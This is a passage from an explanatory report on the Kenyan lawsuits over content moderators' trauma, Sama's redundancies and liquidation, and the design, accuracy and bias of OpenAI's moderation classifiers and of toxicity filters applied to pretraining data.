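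In another case, the High Court explained more clearly why Kenyan courts can hear claims against Meta. Two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal group, accuse Facebook of amplifying hatred during the war in Tigray. Meta argued that its terms of service send such disputes to American courts, but the High Court rejected this in April 2025. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that the judge relied on the fact that Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the claimants filed their petition. Sama ran that centre as a contractor, so its office helped to establish Kenyan jurisdiction over Meta.

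### The psychiatric evidence

The main medical evidence in the dismissal case came in December 2024 from Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. He had examined 144 of the moderators and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) in all of them. WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya's AI Hub* also reports more than 140 such diagnoses and links them to footage of beheadings, child abuse and violent deaths.

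Everyone in this sample was suing, so the finding does not show that all moderators develop PTSD. Claimants have a financial interest in the result, and people with worse symptoms may have been more likely to join the case or volunteer for an examination. But this selection bias can explain only part of the finding. Somewhat more than 200 people lost their jobs in the closure. Unless the true number was twice that, 144 cases would mean that at least a third of them had PTSD, even if everyone Kanyanya did not examine was healthy.

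The cause of the moderators' illness is harder to establish. Many of them were migrants or refugees, and some had lived through war or torture, as Wabe had. They had also lost their jobs and, in many cases, their work permits. To separate the effects of the footage from these other possible causes, a researcher would need to compare the moderators with similar migrants who had done other work at Sama. A court needs less evidence, since a claimant normally has to show only that the work probably caused or worsened the illness.

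None of this is direct evidence about OpenAI's annotators, who read text rather than watching videos. The evidence of harm to them still comes from a few interviews.

### Redundancies and liquidation in 2026

After Sama gave up moderation, it kept working for Meta, mostly on data for AI systems. ITWeb's *Meta contract end sparks 1 100 Sama job cuts* reports that Meta ended its contract for this work in April 2026 and that Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Kenya. Sama said it had tried to save the jobs by talking to Meta.

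Booth (2026) reported in the Guardian that many of the workers had been training AI. A month earlier, news reports had described Kenyan annotators viewing footage from Meta's smart glasses that showed wearers having sex or using the toilet. Sama gave the workers six days' notice of the lay-offs, according to the Oversight Lab, an African technology campaign group advising them. ITWeb reported that the lay-offs were to follow section 40 of Kenya's Employment Act, which ordinarily requires a month's notice to a labour officer or union. Sama may have paid wages in place of notice to the workers themselves, but six days is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the rule.

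Campaigners and Sama explained the loss of Sama's Meta contract differently. The labour rights group Equidem, in *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns*, accused Meta of cutting ties to escape accountability after years of court scrutiny. WeeTracker put more weight on Sama's dependence on a single client. Both explanations could be right, because a supplier with one dominant client has little protection if that client comes to find the relationship embarrassing.

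Another 30 former moderators have sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that one of them, identified in the case only as MAE, accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not obey.

On 9 November 2026, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that, according to a letter to creditors, Sama was winding down and liquidating its assets. No other news organisation is known to have independently confirmed the letter. Sama blames the lawsuits, but it had also lost the Meta contract seven months earlier, and the cost of the litigation is not public.

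#### What liquidation could mean for the claimants

In a liquidation, a liquidator sells what a company owns and divides the money among those it owes. Creditors with security, such as a bank with a charge over property, can normally take the value of that security first. The costs of the liquidation also have priority, as do certain unpaid wages up to a limit. Compensation for trauma or unfair dismissal would mostly rank with ordinary debts, whose creditors share whatever remains in proportion to what they are owed.

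Claimants can win in full against an insolvent company and still receive very little. Sama's assets and debts are not public, so the following figures are invented. If 100 million shillings remained for ordinary creditors and the liquidator accepted claims of 4 billion, each creditor would receive 2.5% of what it was owed. A moderator awarded 120 million shillings would get 3 million.

They could also wait a long time. According to allAfrica's *Kenya: Banda Homes Creditors Set for Fresh Meeting* (2026), the creditors of a property firm were still preparing to meet its liquidator in November 2026, in a case that dates from 2021. The notice did not include how much they might recover. If a court orders the liquidation, claimants need the court's permission to continue a lawsuit against the company.

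The effect on the lawsuits depends on which company is closing. The defendant in Motaung's case and the dismissal case is Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, but Sama has its headquarters in San Francisco. If an American parent were liquidated, its Kenyan subsidiary would not automatically dissolve, though it could be left without money.

Sama's liquidation would not release Meta from the cases, but it makes the dispute over Meta's role much more important, because Meta may now be the only defendant that can pay. If the courts decide that Sama alone employed the moderators and that Meta owed them nothing, the moderators could win against Sama and still collect very little.

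### Pay and conditions in 2025 and 2026

The lowest salary Fairwork found at Sama in 2025 was only slightly higher than what OpenAI's most junior annotators had earned in 2022, including the bonus for explicit material, and prices had risen since. Sama continued to defend its conditions, saying in Citizen Digital's *Samasource to fire 1,108 employees* that its teams received living wages, full medical benefits and on-site counselling from licensed practitioners. Fairwork's assessment contradicts the claim about wages.

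Conditions elsewhere in the industry may be worse. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that data labellers in Kenya often earn just a few dollars a day, less than the roughly $12 a shift that the lowest-paid OpenAI annotators took home. The daily figure is imprecise, and some labellers may work short or irregular hours. But a job at Sama at least came with a monthly salary, while many labellers now depend on an algorithm to assign them tasks.

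Koebler's main example is Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame, then worked a second job posing as various characters in sexual chats with lonely customers. He developed insomnia and PTSD, and the work damaged his relationship with his wife. Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan organisation that campaigns for better pay, benefits and mental health care, and for an end to the harshest non-disclosure agreements. These agreements can stop workers from describing what they did even to people who might help them.

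In February 2026 the association held a membership drive in Nairobi, one of its largest events. Its demands resemble those of the 2023 petition, which suggests that little had changed for annotators since then.

### Whether the client is responsible

Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs and has tended to see the lawsuits as a threat to them. Gathimba argues that it has in effect taken Meta's side. The clearest evidence is the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024, which thirty-five technology workers have challenged in the High Court with the Oversight Lab's support. The workers say that Meta and Sama lobbied for the bill after losing the 2024 appeal, to protect themselves from future lawsuits, and that the Senate passed it without the public consultation the constitution requires (Samson Nderi, *Kenya: Tech workers challenge bill*, 2025).

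The workers also say that Kenya's president announced in December 2024 that he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. They say the majority leader confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments unless the bill passed. The president's speech was public, but the account of the lobbying is the workers' allegation. The court was due to hear the challenge in October 2025.

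The 1,108 redundancies give the government's worry about jobs some basis. But a law that shielded clients would not have saved the jobs of Sama's workers if Meta had left for another reason, and would have left them with a claim against an insolvent contractor. The Oversight Lab wants the opposite kind of law. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reports that the group called in November for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It argues that workers can now pursue only the contractor, not the company that benefited from their work.

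Under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, adopted in 2011, companies should try to prevent harm directly linked to their operations through a supplier, even when they did not contribute to it. By that standard, OpenAI should have checked whether Sama's annotators could see a counsellor in practice, and Meta should have done the same for the moderators. But the principles are not binding, so a worker cannot sue a company for breaching them.

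#### OpenAI's position

No court has examined OpenAI's claim that Sama alone was responsible for the annotators' pay and care, or decided whether OpenAI is liable. The Meta rulings would help annotators who wanted to sue OpenAI, since they too worked in Nairobi for a foreign company whose product Kenyans use. But the High Court relied on a review centre that was still operating when the Ethiopian claimants filed their petition, whereas the labelling for OpenAI ended in March 2022.

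They would then have to show that OpenAI controlled their work closely enough to owe them a duty. The labeller's question to OpenAI's researchers about how to classify a story is some evidence of direct contact, but a client can answer questions about a task without becoming an employer. Time is also an obstacle, because Kenyan law ordinarily allows three years for a claim based on an employment contract, and that period ran out in 2025. A petition based on constitutional rights, the route the moderators took, has no fixed deadline, but a judge can more easily refuse the annotators the longer they wait.

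## OpenAI's moderation classifier of 2022

In August 2022, five months after Sama delivered its last labels, OpenAI released the Moderation endpoint, a free filter for developers that scores text for several kinds of harmful content. At launch, OpenAI offered it only for checking text from its own models. Markov and colleagues, who built the classifier behind it, published an unusually detailed account of how they turned human labels into a filter.

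OpenAI has not disclosed whether the Nairobi labels trained this model. Markov and colleagues thank their data workers and mention "data vendors" without naming any. They write that counsellors vetted all annotators beforehand and that annotators could opt out at any time, whereas Sama's workers described much weaker support. The paper's severity codes, S3 for sexual content involving minors and S2 for other sexual acts that could be illegal, resemble the C4 and C3 on Sama's bill for images. The two projects may have used related policies, but that would not show that they shared labels.

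### Categories, instructions and audits

Five of the classifier's eight outputs correspond to the main categories on OpenAI's list. The other three cover the most severe grades: sexual content involving minors, hate that threatens or calls for violence, and extremely graphic violence. The scale also has grades for acceptable text, such as S0 for sex education and V0 for a neutral description of violence. Markov and colleagues found that finer grades reduced disagreement between annotators, probably because borderline passages had their own grade.

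OpenAI's auditors relabelled some of the annotators' work to check its quality. Simple agreement between annotator and auditor was a poor measure because harmful passages are rare. If 4 passages in 10,000 involve self-harm, an annotator who labels everything harmless will agree with a perfect auditor 99.96% of the time. For each category, the auditors therefore checked ten passages that annotators had labelled as undesired, which could reveal labels that were too strict. They also checked ten that the current model rated as more than 50% likely to be undesired, which could reveal harmful passages that annotators had missed.

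The researchers also used models to look for labelling mistakes. They split the training data in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model score the other half. Auditors then checked a sample of the passages where the model's prediction differed from the label. If more than 30% of the sample was mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the mismatched passages.

### From scores to decisions

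The classifier started as a small GPT model. Such a model converts a passage into a long list of numbers, and its last layer uses them to predict the next word. The researchers replaced that layer with eight small networks, called heads, each of which scores the passage for one category, so the finished classifier cannot write text. They then trained the model on the labelled passages. One larger network with eight outputs worked less well because the categories interfered with one another.

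To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, gives the current version's scores for a still from a war film. The image scores 0.86 for violence, which the classifier flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not. A children's website could set its own threshold for graphic violence at 0.3 and block the image on both grounds, while a film archive might ignore both scores. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policies rather than block content automatically.

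The choice of threshold trades one kind of error for another. Two measures describe the trade:

precision = harmful passages flagged / all passages flagged

recall = harmful passages flagged / all harmful passages

Lowering the threshold flags more of the harmful passages, which raises recall, but usually also flags more harmless ones, which lowers precision. To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers plot precision against recall at every threshold and measure the area under the curve. This area, the AUPRC, is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall.

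A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1. Random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of harmful passages in the test set. An AUPRC of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance if half the test passages are harmful, but very good if only one in a thousand is. This is why AUPRCs from different test sets are not directly comparable.

### Why rare content causes so many false alarms

Among the user prompts that OpenAI sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats. A million such prompts would include about 400 on self-harm. A filter that caught 90% of self-harm prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of all others would catch 360 of them, miss 40, and raise 9,996 false alarms. Its precision would be about 3.5% (360 correct flags out of 10,356).

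On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the same filter would have a precision of 99%. Its false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.036% for even half of its flags on the real traffic to be correct.

Whether 3.5% is good enough depends on what the company does with flagged prompts. If it banned every user whose prompt the filter flagged, it would wrongly ban thousands of people. But if it sent the flagged prompts to human reviewers, they would read about 10,000 prompts instead of a million and still see 90% of the self-harm cases.

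Social media posts pose the same difficulty. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested automated hate detection on tweets in several languages. Precision was low even when the detectors flagged only their highest-scoring tweets. Of the top 0.5% by score, an average of 38% were offensive but did not target a protected group. Lowering the threshold to catch more hate produced more false alarms.

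### Active learning and what annotators read

Because harmful prompts are rare, annotators who read randomly chosen prompts spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. Markov and colleagues used active learning, in which the current model's scores help determine which passages are most worth labelling. The model first scored a large random sample of real traffic. The researchers then selected some passages at random, some with high scores, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. Annotators labelled these passages, and the researchers retrained the model and repeated the process.

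To test the method, the researchers started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data and ran three rounds. In each round the model scored 500,000 real samples, and the researchers chose about 2,000 of them for labelling, either at random or by active learning. Of the random samples, 3.4% were harmful, compared with 40.5% of those chosen by active learning. Active learning raised the share of sexual content involving minors tenfold and that of hateful threats 22-fold. After three rounds, the classifiers trained with active learning had improved more in every category than those trained on random samples.

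Markov and colleagues present this as a gain in efficiency, since the model learns more from each label. They do not discuss the effect on annotators. By their figures, a person who labels 2,000 passages chosen by active learning reads about twelve times as much harmful text as someone who labels 2,000 random ones. On a shift of 70 passages, the quota Sama stated for its Nairobi workers, the number of harmful passages would rise from two or three to 28. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that OpenAI chose Sama's passages this way.

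Active learning reduces the total amount of reading. Annotators would have to read about 23,600 randomly selected passages to find 809 harmful ones. They would see the same amount of abuse, but spread over nearly twelve times as many shifts. An employer could reduce the abuse in each shift by mixing in harmless passages or shortening shifts, though either would cost money. The client's researchers choose the passages, so they partly determine how hard the work is, even if a contractor employs the annotators.

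### Synthetic examples and labels on real traffic

For the rarest categories, the researchers had GPT-3 write examples. They used one template to request a forum post about self-harm by a teenage girl's friend, with the word "camera" and a few writing errors in the text. Random changes to these details made the examples more varied. People still labelled the initial examples. When the researchers skipped this step and assumed that each text was as harmful or harmless as the prompt had requested, adding many such texts made the classifier worse.

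Synthetic text also helped with a bias in early versions of the classifier, which gave the phrase "black women" a high score for hate. Abusive posts mention some groups so often that a model can learn to treat the group's name as a sign of abuse. The researchers responded with templates such as "[subject] is selfish", in which the subject was sometimes a group of people and sometimes an object, such as a black blanket. Only the sentences about people counted as hateful, so the model had to learn that neither the insult nor the identity word was enough by itself.

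The researchers compared three training sets by training a classifier on each and testing it on real traffic. The table gives the AUPRC for hate and for the two categories where the classifier was weakest at first.

| Training data | Hate | Self-harm | Extremely graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
| The same, plus 69,000 synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.093 |
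| The same, plus 60,000 labelled real samples | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.443 |

The real samples improved the classifier more than the synthetic ones did in every category except sexual content involving minors, or seven of the eight. For extremely graphic violence, the synthetic examples made the classifier worse. This is good evidence that in 2022 OpenAI needed people to read and label real traffic, and could not rely on public datasets and synthetic text.

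The experiment probably overstates the advantage of real samples, because they came from the same traffic as the test data. The researchers also added them last and did not test a classifier trained on real samples without the synthetic ones. The public examples had human labels too, so the comparison partly reflects which texts people labelled, not only how many. Newer language models can write more varied examples than templates or GPT-3, which may have narrowed the gap.

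Unlabelled real text could replace some of the labels. In another experiment, the researchers used 100,000 unlabelled real samples to train the classifier to represent public text and real traffic in the same way. When only the public examples were labelled, this raised the AUPRC for self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281, less than half of what the labelled real samples achieved. The technique made the classifier slightly worse when it already had plenty of labelled real samples of hate.

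#### Errors that remained

The templates reduced the bias but did not remove it. The word "gay" could still raise a passage's score for hate, and "her" could raise its score for sexual content. The classifier could also label the phrase "all immigrants." as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples that contained it were hateful. The "#" symbol raised the hate score too, probably because many of the hateful examples were tweets.

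To see which words the classifier relied on, the researchers removed words from training passages one at a time until the score fell below 0.8. The average passage shrank from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments appeared to be harmful, so the classifier was usually responding to the right words. But if 16 characters were enough for a high score, the score may have depended little on whether the writer was using the words or quoting them. The classifier also handled misspellings and spaced-out letters badly, so abusive users could easily evade it.

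### Comparison with Perspective API

Perspective API, the detector used for *RealToxicityPrompts*, comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Markov and colleagues compared it with their classifier on several test sets. On OpenAI's test set, their classifier had an AUPRC of 0.797 for hate, against 0.691 for Perspective. On Jigsaw's test set, Perspective did better on four of the five labels, including threats (0.749 against 0.614), even though OpenAI had trained its classifier on some of Jigsaw's other data.

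Each classifier did best on tests that used its own definitions. Perspective's threat category covers intentions to hurt someone, while OpenAI's violence category also includes graphic descriptions of injury. A low threat score for a gory passage is therefore correct under Perspective's definition but counts as a miss on OpenAI's test. Some of the comparisons were also rough. The researchers used the highest of Perspective's scores for sexual explicitness, profanity and flirtation as its score for sexual content, so a comment could count as sexual just because it contained swearing.

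The differences were smaller on other researchers' test sets, which give a fairer comparison. For hateful posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.905 and Perspective 0.875. OpenAI's classifier also did better on hateful tweets, but Perspective was better at finding tweets that were offensive in a broader sense.

An independent audit found that both filters' errors varied greatly with the kind of text. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five commercial filters in 2024, before OpenAI replaced its model. These are their results for three collections of text:

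| Collection | OpenAI: harmless text flagged | OpenAI: hateful text missed | Perspective: harmless text flagged | Perspective: hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (longer comments, labelled by Jigsaw) | 17% | 26% | 3% | 21% |
| HateXplain (short, explicit posts) | 41% | 9% | 42% | 21% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (implied stereotypes) | 9% | 53% | 22% | 55% |

Perspective again did well on text that Jigsaw had labelled. Both filters missed more than half of the hate expressed through implied stereotypes, which often contains no slur or threat. Hartmann and colleagues also found that the commercial filters often relied on identity words such as "black", a weakness OpenAI had found in early versions of its own filter. They wrongly flagged slurs that members of a group had reclaimed and replies that argued against hate.

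Some of these errors came from the choice of threshold, because the filters ranked passages better than their yes-or-no decisions suggested. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give developers more guidance on setting thresholds. Developers who use Perspective will need a replacement, because the service will close after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers will then be unable to repeat older toxicity measurements with the original tool.

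### The 2024 successor

In September 2024 OpenAI replaced the classifier with one built on GPT-4o, a much larger model that also accepts images. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) describes two new categories for advice on wrongdoing, one of them for violent wrongdoing. The company also calibrated the scores, so that about 80% of passages with a score of 0.8 should break the rule. This makes thresholds easier to choose, although the scores may still be inaccurate for a developer whose traffic differs from OpenAI's.

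The new model improved most in languages other than English, which had made up only about 5% of the original classifier's training samples. In a test of 40 languages, it did better than the old model in 98% of them, and its performance in Bengali was 5.6 times the old model's. In English, the gains varied by category. In 2026, OpenAI published the new model's AUPRCs on its public test set, which Markov and colleagues had also used for the original classifier.

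| Category | 2022 classifier | 2024 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Graphic violence | 0.606 | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Hate with threats | 0.727 | 0.711 |

Detection of harassment and violence improved considerably, but detection of hate did not improve. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI may have changed its definitions since people labelled the test set. The lack of improvement on hate may also be because people disagree about what counts as hateful, so a more capable model cannot do much better against one fixed set of labels. OpenAI accepts that the 2024 model may still be biased against some groups, but the only figures it has published on this are from the 2022 experiment. OpenAI still recommended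 the 2024 model in its guide for developers in November 2026.

### Filters that read a written policy

A classifier like the one from 2022 infers its rules from labelled examples, so changing the policy means collecting new labels and training again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that instead take a written policy along with the passage to be classified. The model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict, and a developer can change the rules just by editing the policy.

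These filters need fewer labels for each new rule, but they still depend on human judgement. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool it modelled gpt-oss-safeguard on, by rewarding it for matching human experts' decisions. The company also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82.9% on the 2022 test set. When it had to apply several policies to a passage and get every one right, it succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner.

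Reasoning about every message is slow and expensive, so for topics such as self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers with high recall to find the relevant messages, and Safety Reasoner examines only those. When real cases are rare, a second check can greatly raise precision. In the earlier example, the first filter flagged 360 self-harm prompts and about 10,000 others. If a second filter kept 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms, about 324 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain. Precision would rise from 3.5% to 76%, although recall would fall from 90% to 81%. Real filters would probably do less well, because a prompt that one misclassifies is more likely to be misclassified by the other.

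Long policies remain difficult for models. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations, each with policies at three levels of difficulty. The models had to list every rule that a conversation broke, usually about six. When the rules were independent, GPT-5.5 gave exactly the right list 54.0% of the time. That fell to 35.3% when some rules had exceptions or applied only under certain conditions, and to 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts.

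The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did much worse, scoring 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2%. When it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy set out for it, its score on rules with exceptions and conditions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. So it could apply many of the rules but could not keep track of a whole policy at once. The test is demanding because one wrong rule makes the entire list wrong. Language models wrote the conversations, policies and labels, though human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked.

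Some of the errors resemble those of 2022. GPT-5.5 sometimes reacted to a keyword regardless of who was speaking, and treated statements the chatbot had quoted or denied as ones it endorsed. Models also applied exceptions too readily, when one phrase seemed to match but other details ruled the exception out.

Bias against particular groups is harder to measure than it seemed from early tests. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested language models as hate speech classifiers. One of them, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, but at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Much of the gap came from the test itself, which included reclaimed slurs for only some groups. Statements with reclaimed slurs accounted for 8 of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people. The gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points in a comparison of sentences that differed only in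 the group they named. In the same comparison, the models still missed hate against some groups more often than identical hate against others.

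## Removing toxic text before a model is trained

OpenAI has confirmed that the work in Nairobi also helped to remove toxic data from training sets. Such filtering is meant to prevent a model from learning toxic text and then repeating it. It also has an advantage over a filter on outputs, which anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch off.

OpenAI has not published what it removed with the Nairobi labels or what difference this made, so the evidence comes from other researchers' experiments.

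### How far filtering reduces toxic output

For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a large collection of web pages. C4's makers had already removed pages containing blocklisted words. Welbl and colleagues scored the remaining documents with Perspective API, deleted those above a threshold, and trained a new model on the rest. The table gives the chance that a model produced at least one toxic passage in 25 attempts on RealToxicityPrompts.

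| Model | Share of C4 kept | After toxic openings | After harmless openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further filtering | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |
| Filter on outputs only | 100% | 31% | 5% |

Filtering toxic text out of the training data made models' output less toxic, but the model with the strictest filter still produced abuse fairly often. That filter was also very wasteful, deleting 78% of C4 when only 0.6% had a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. The resulting model predicted ordinary web text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size, and its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

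Filtering the model's outputs worked better on this measure and removed no training data. The filter sampled up to four passages from the unfiltered model and returned the first that a separate classifier rated as harmless, or the least toxic if none passed. Combining it with the strictest data filter lowered the two figures to 8% and 1%.

The strictly filtered models were probably less toxic than these scores suggest. When Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate the passages, most of those that Perspective still scored as very toxic turned out to be harmless. About 30.2% of the strictest model's continuations with a score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Perspective's mistakes about identity words distorted these scores, and the researchers had used the same tool to filter the training data.

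### Whose text the filters remove

Mistakes of this kind often begin with the labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on each of two widely used collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for offensiveness or abuse. The first classifier wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. The second wrongly marked 26.0% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in white-aligned English. It also missed 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets labelled as abuse, hate or spam, compared with 4.2% of those in African American English.

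These rates would not apply to ordinary web pages, because the tweets in the first collection were found by searching Twitter for terms from a hate speech database. The researchers also inferred each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. But the difficulty is clear from the phrases they tested on Perspective, which gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, though the second phrase means the same and is inoffensive to speakers of the dialect.

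Sap and colleagues then tested whether better instructions would help. They had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets and told some of them the writer's likely dialect or race. With this information, the average rating of whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, though some workers may just have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. A review, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), describes a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way. No comparable test of the Nairobi labels is public.

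Filters can have the same effect without any annotators. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) counted documents in African American English in C4 with and without its blocklist. By their counts, the blocklist removed about 37% of these documents but less than 8% of the whole collection. These counts are rough, because native speakers who checked a sample found features of the dialect in fewer than half the documents. Some of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The material also included song lyrics, and many lyrics contain words that any blocklist would catch. Still, most of the 16 filters the researchers tested were more likely to keep text in the English associated with white Americans than text in African American English.

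A model trained on filtered text is worse at the language that the filter removed. Welbl and colleagues measured this with loss, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. Their unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. Filtering raised both losses, but the loss for female actors rose more. Among ethnic groups, loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. It also rose more for tweets in African American English than for white-aligned tweets, although the unfiltered model was already worse at predicting them.

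Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern without removing any pretraining data. They tested extra training on non-toxic text, two methods of steering word choice, and an output filter on an already trained GPT-2 model. One steering method, PPLM, multiplied perplexity, a measure derived from loss, by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. The other, GeDi, at high strength raised the ratio of perplexity on African American English to perplexity on white-aligned English from about 3 to almost 400.

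The second figure exaggerates the practical damage, because GeDi distorts a model's probabilities so heavily that perplexity becomes hard to interpret. But crowdworkers who compared the models' continuations also found the detoxified models worse after prompts in African American English, especially at staying on topic. Xu and colleagues trace the damage to the labelled data that all four methods relied on.

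Later studies suggest that the problem persists. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a popular toxicity classifier scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed the filters described in 55 technical reports and found that these filters reduce harmful content but leave vulnerable groups even more underrepresented.

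Stranisci and a different team then compared four pretraining filters with three models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*). All the sentences they compared had triggered at least one filter. A blocklist of sexual words flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged slightly fewer of the transgender mentions, because it had no terms aimed at transgender people. In a smaller sample, two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filtered text. The researchers deliberately included many disputed cases in that sample, so the figure can't be applied to the web as a whole.

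Developers could fix much of this with better labels and less crude filters. It is harder to say whether they would want to remove all toxic text even with a perfect filter.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added toxic text to the training data instead of filtering it out. They trained a series of one-billion-parameter models on C4 and varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The posts made up 0% to 25% of the training text, in steps of five percentage points. The researchers kept the amount of C4 the same so that no model would do worse for lack of clean text, and they trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

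Li and colleagues first used probes to measure how clearly the models represented toxicity. A probe is a simple classifier that uses a network's internal activity to tell toxic passages from harmless ones. The more accurate it is, the more distinctly the network represents the difference. They trained one for every attention head, a component that passes information between words. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the one trained on none, but the 4chan model also had more heads whose probes were very accurate, and those heads are the most useful for correcting a model later.

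The proposed explanation is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so many concepts share dimensions. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn, patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap shrank as they became more common. If toxicity is rare in a model's training data, its representation may overlap with those of harmless subjects, and suppressing it will damage those representations too. More toxic examples would give toxicity a more separate representation, which developers could suppress with less damage to the others.

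To test this, Li and colleagues tried several corrections: a prompt asking for respectful language, further training on example conversations, DPO on general preference data, and steering, which shifts the activity of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on RealToxicityPrompts and on ToxiGen, a set of texts about minority groups.

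| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

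The 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model without correction, but less toxic with any of the corrections. The DPO result matters most for ordinary practice because preference training is widely used. DPO barely changed the clean model's score on RealToxicityPrompts but cut the 4chan model's by more than two thirds, and afterwards the two models predicted ordinary text about equally well.

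Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general ability more than the clean model's, which makes its result less impressive. The 4chan model's loss rose to 3.23, against 2.88 for the clean model. It is fairer to compare the strongly steered clean model with the 4chan model under medium steering, which had a loss of 2.85. The 4chan model still did much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

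With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the training data, and rose again beyond that. The researchers chose 10% after seeing these results, which makes the comparison look slightly better than it should. Toxic pages make up only a few per cent of common web datasets, so the 5% model is closer to what a developer would get by not filtering. After DPO, the 5% model scored 19.9 on RealToxicityPrompts, roughly midway between the clean model and the 10% model.

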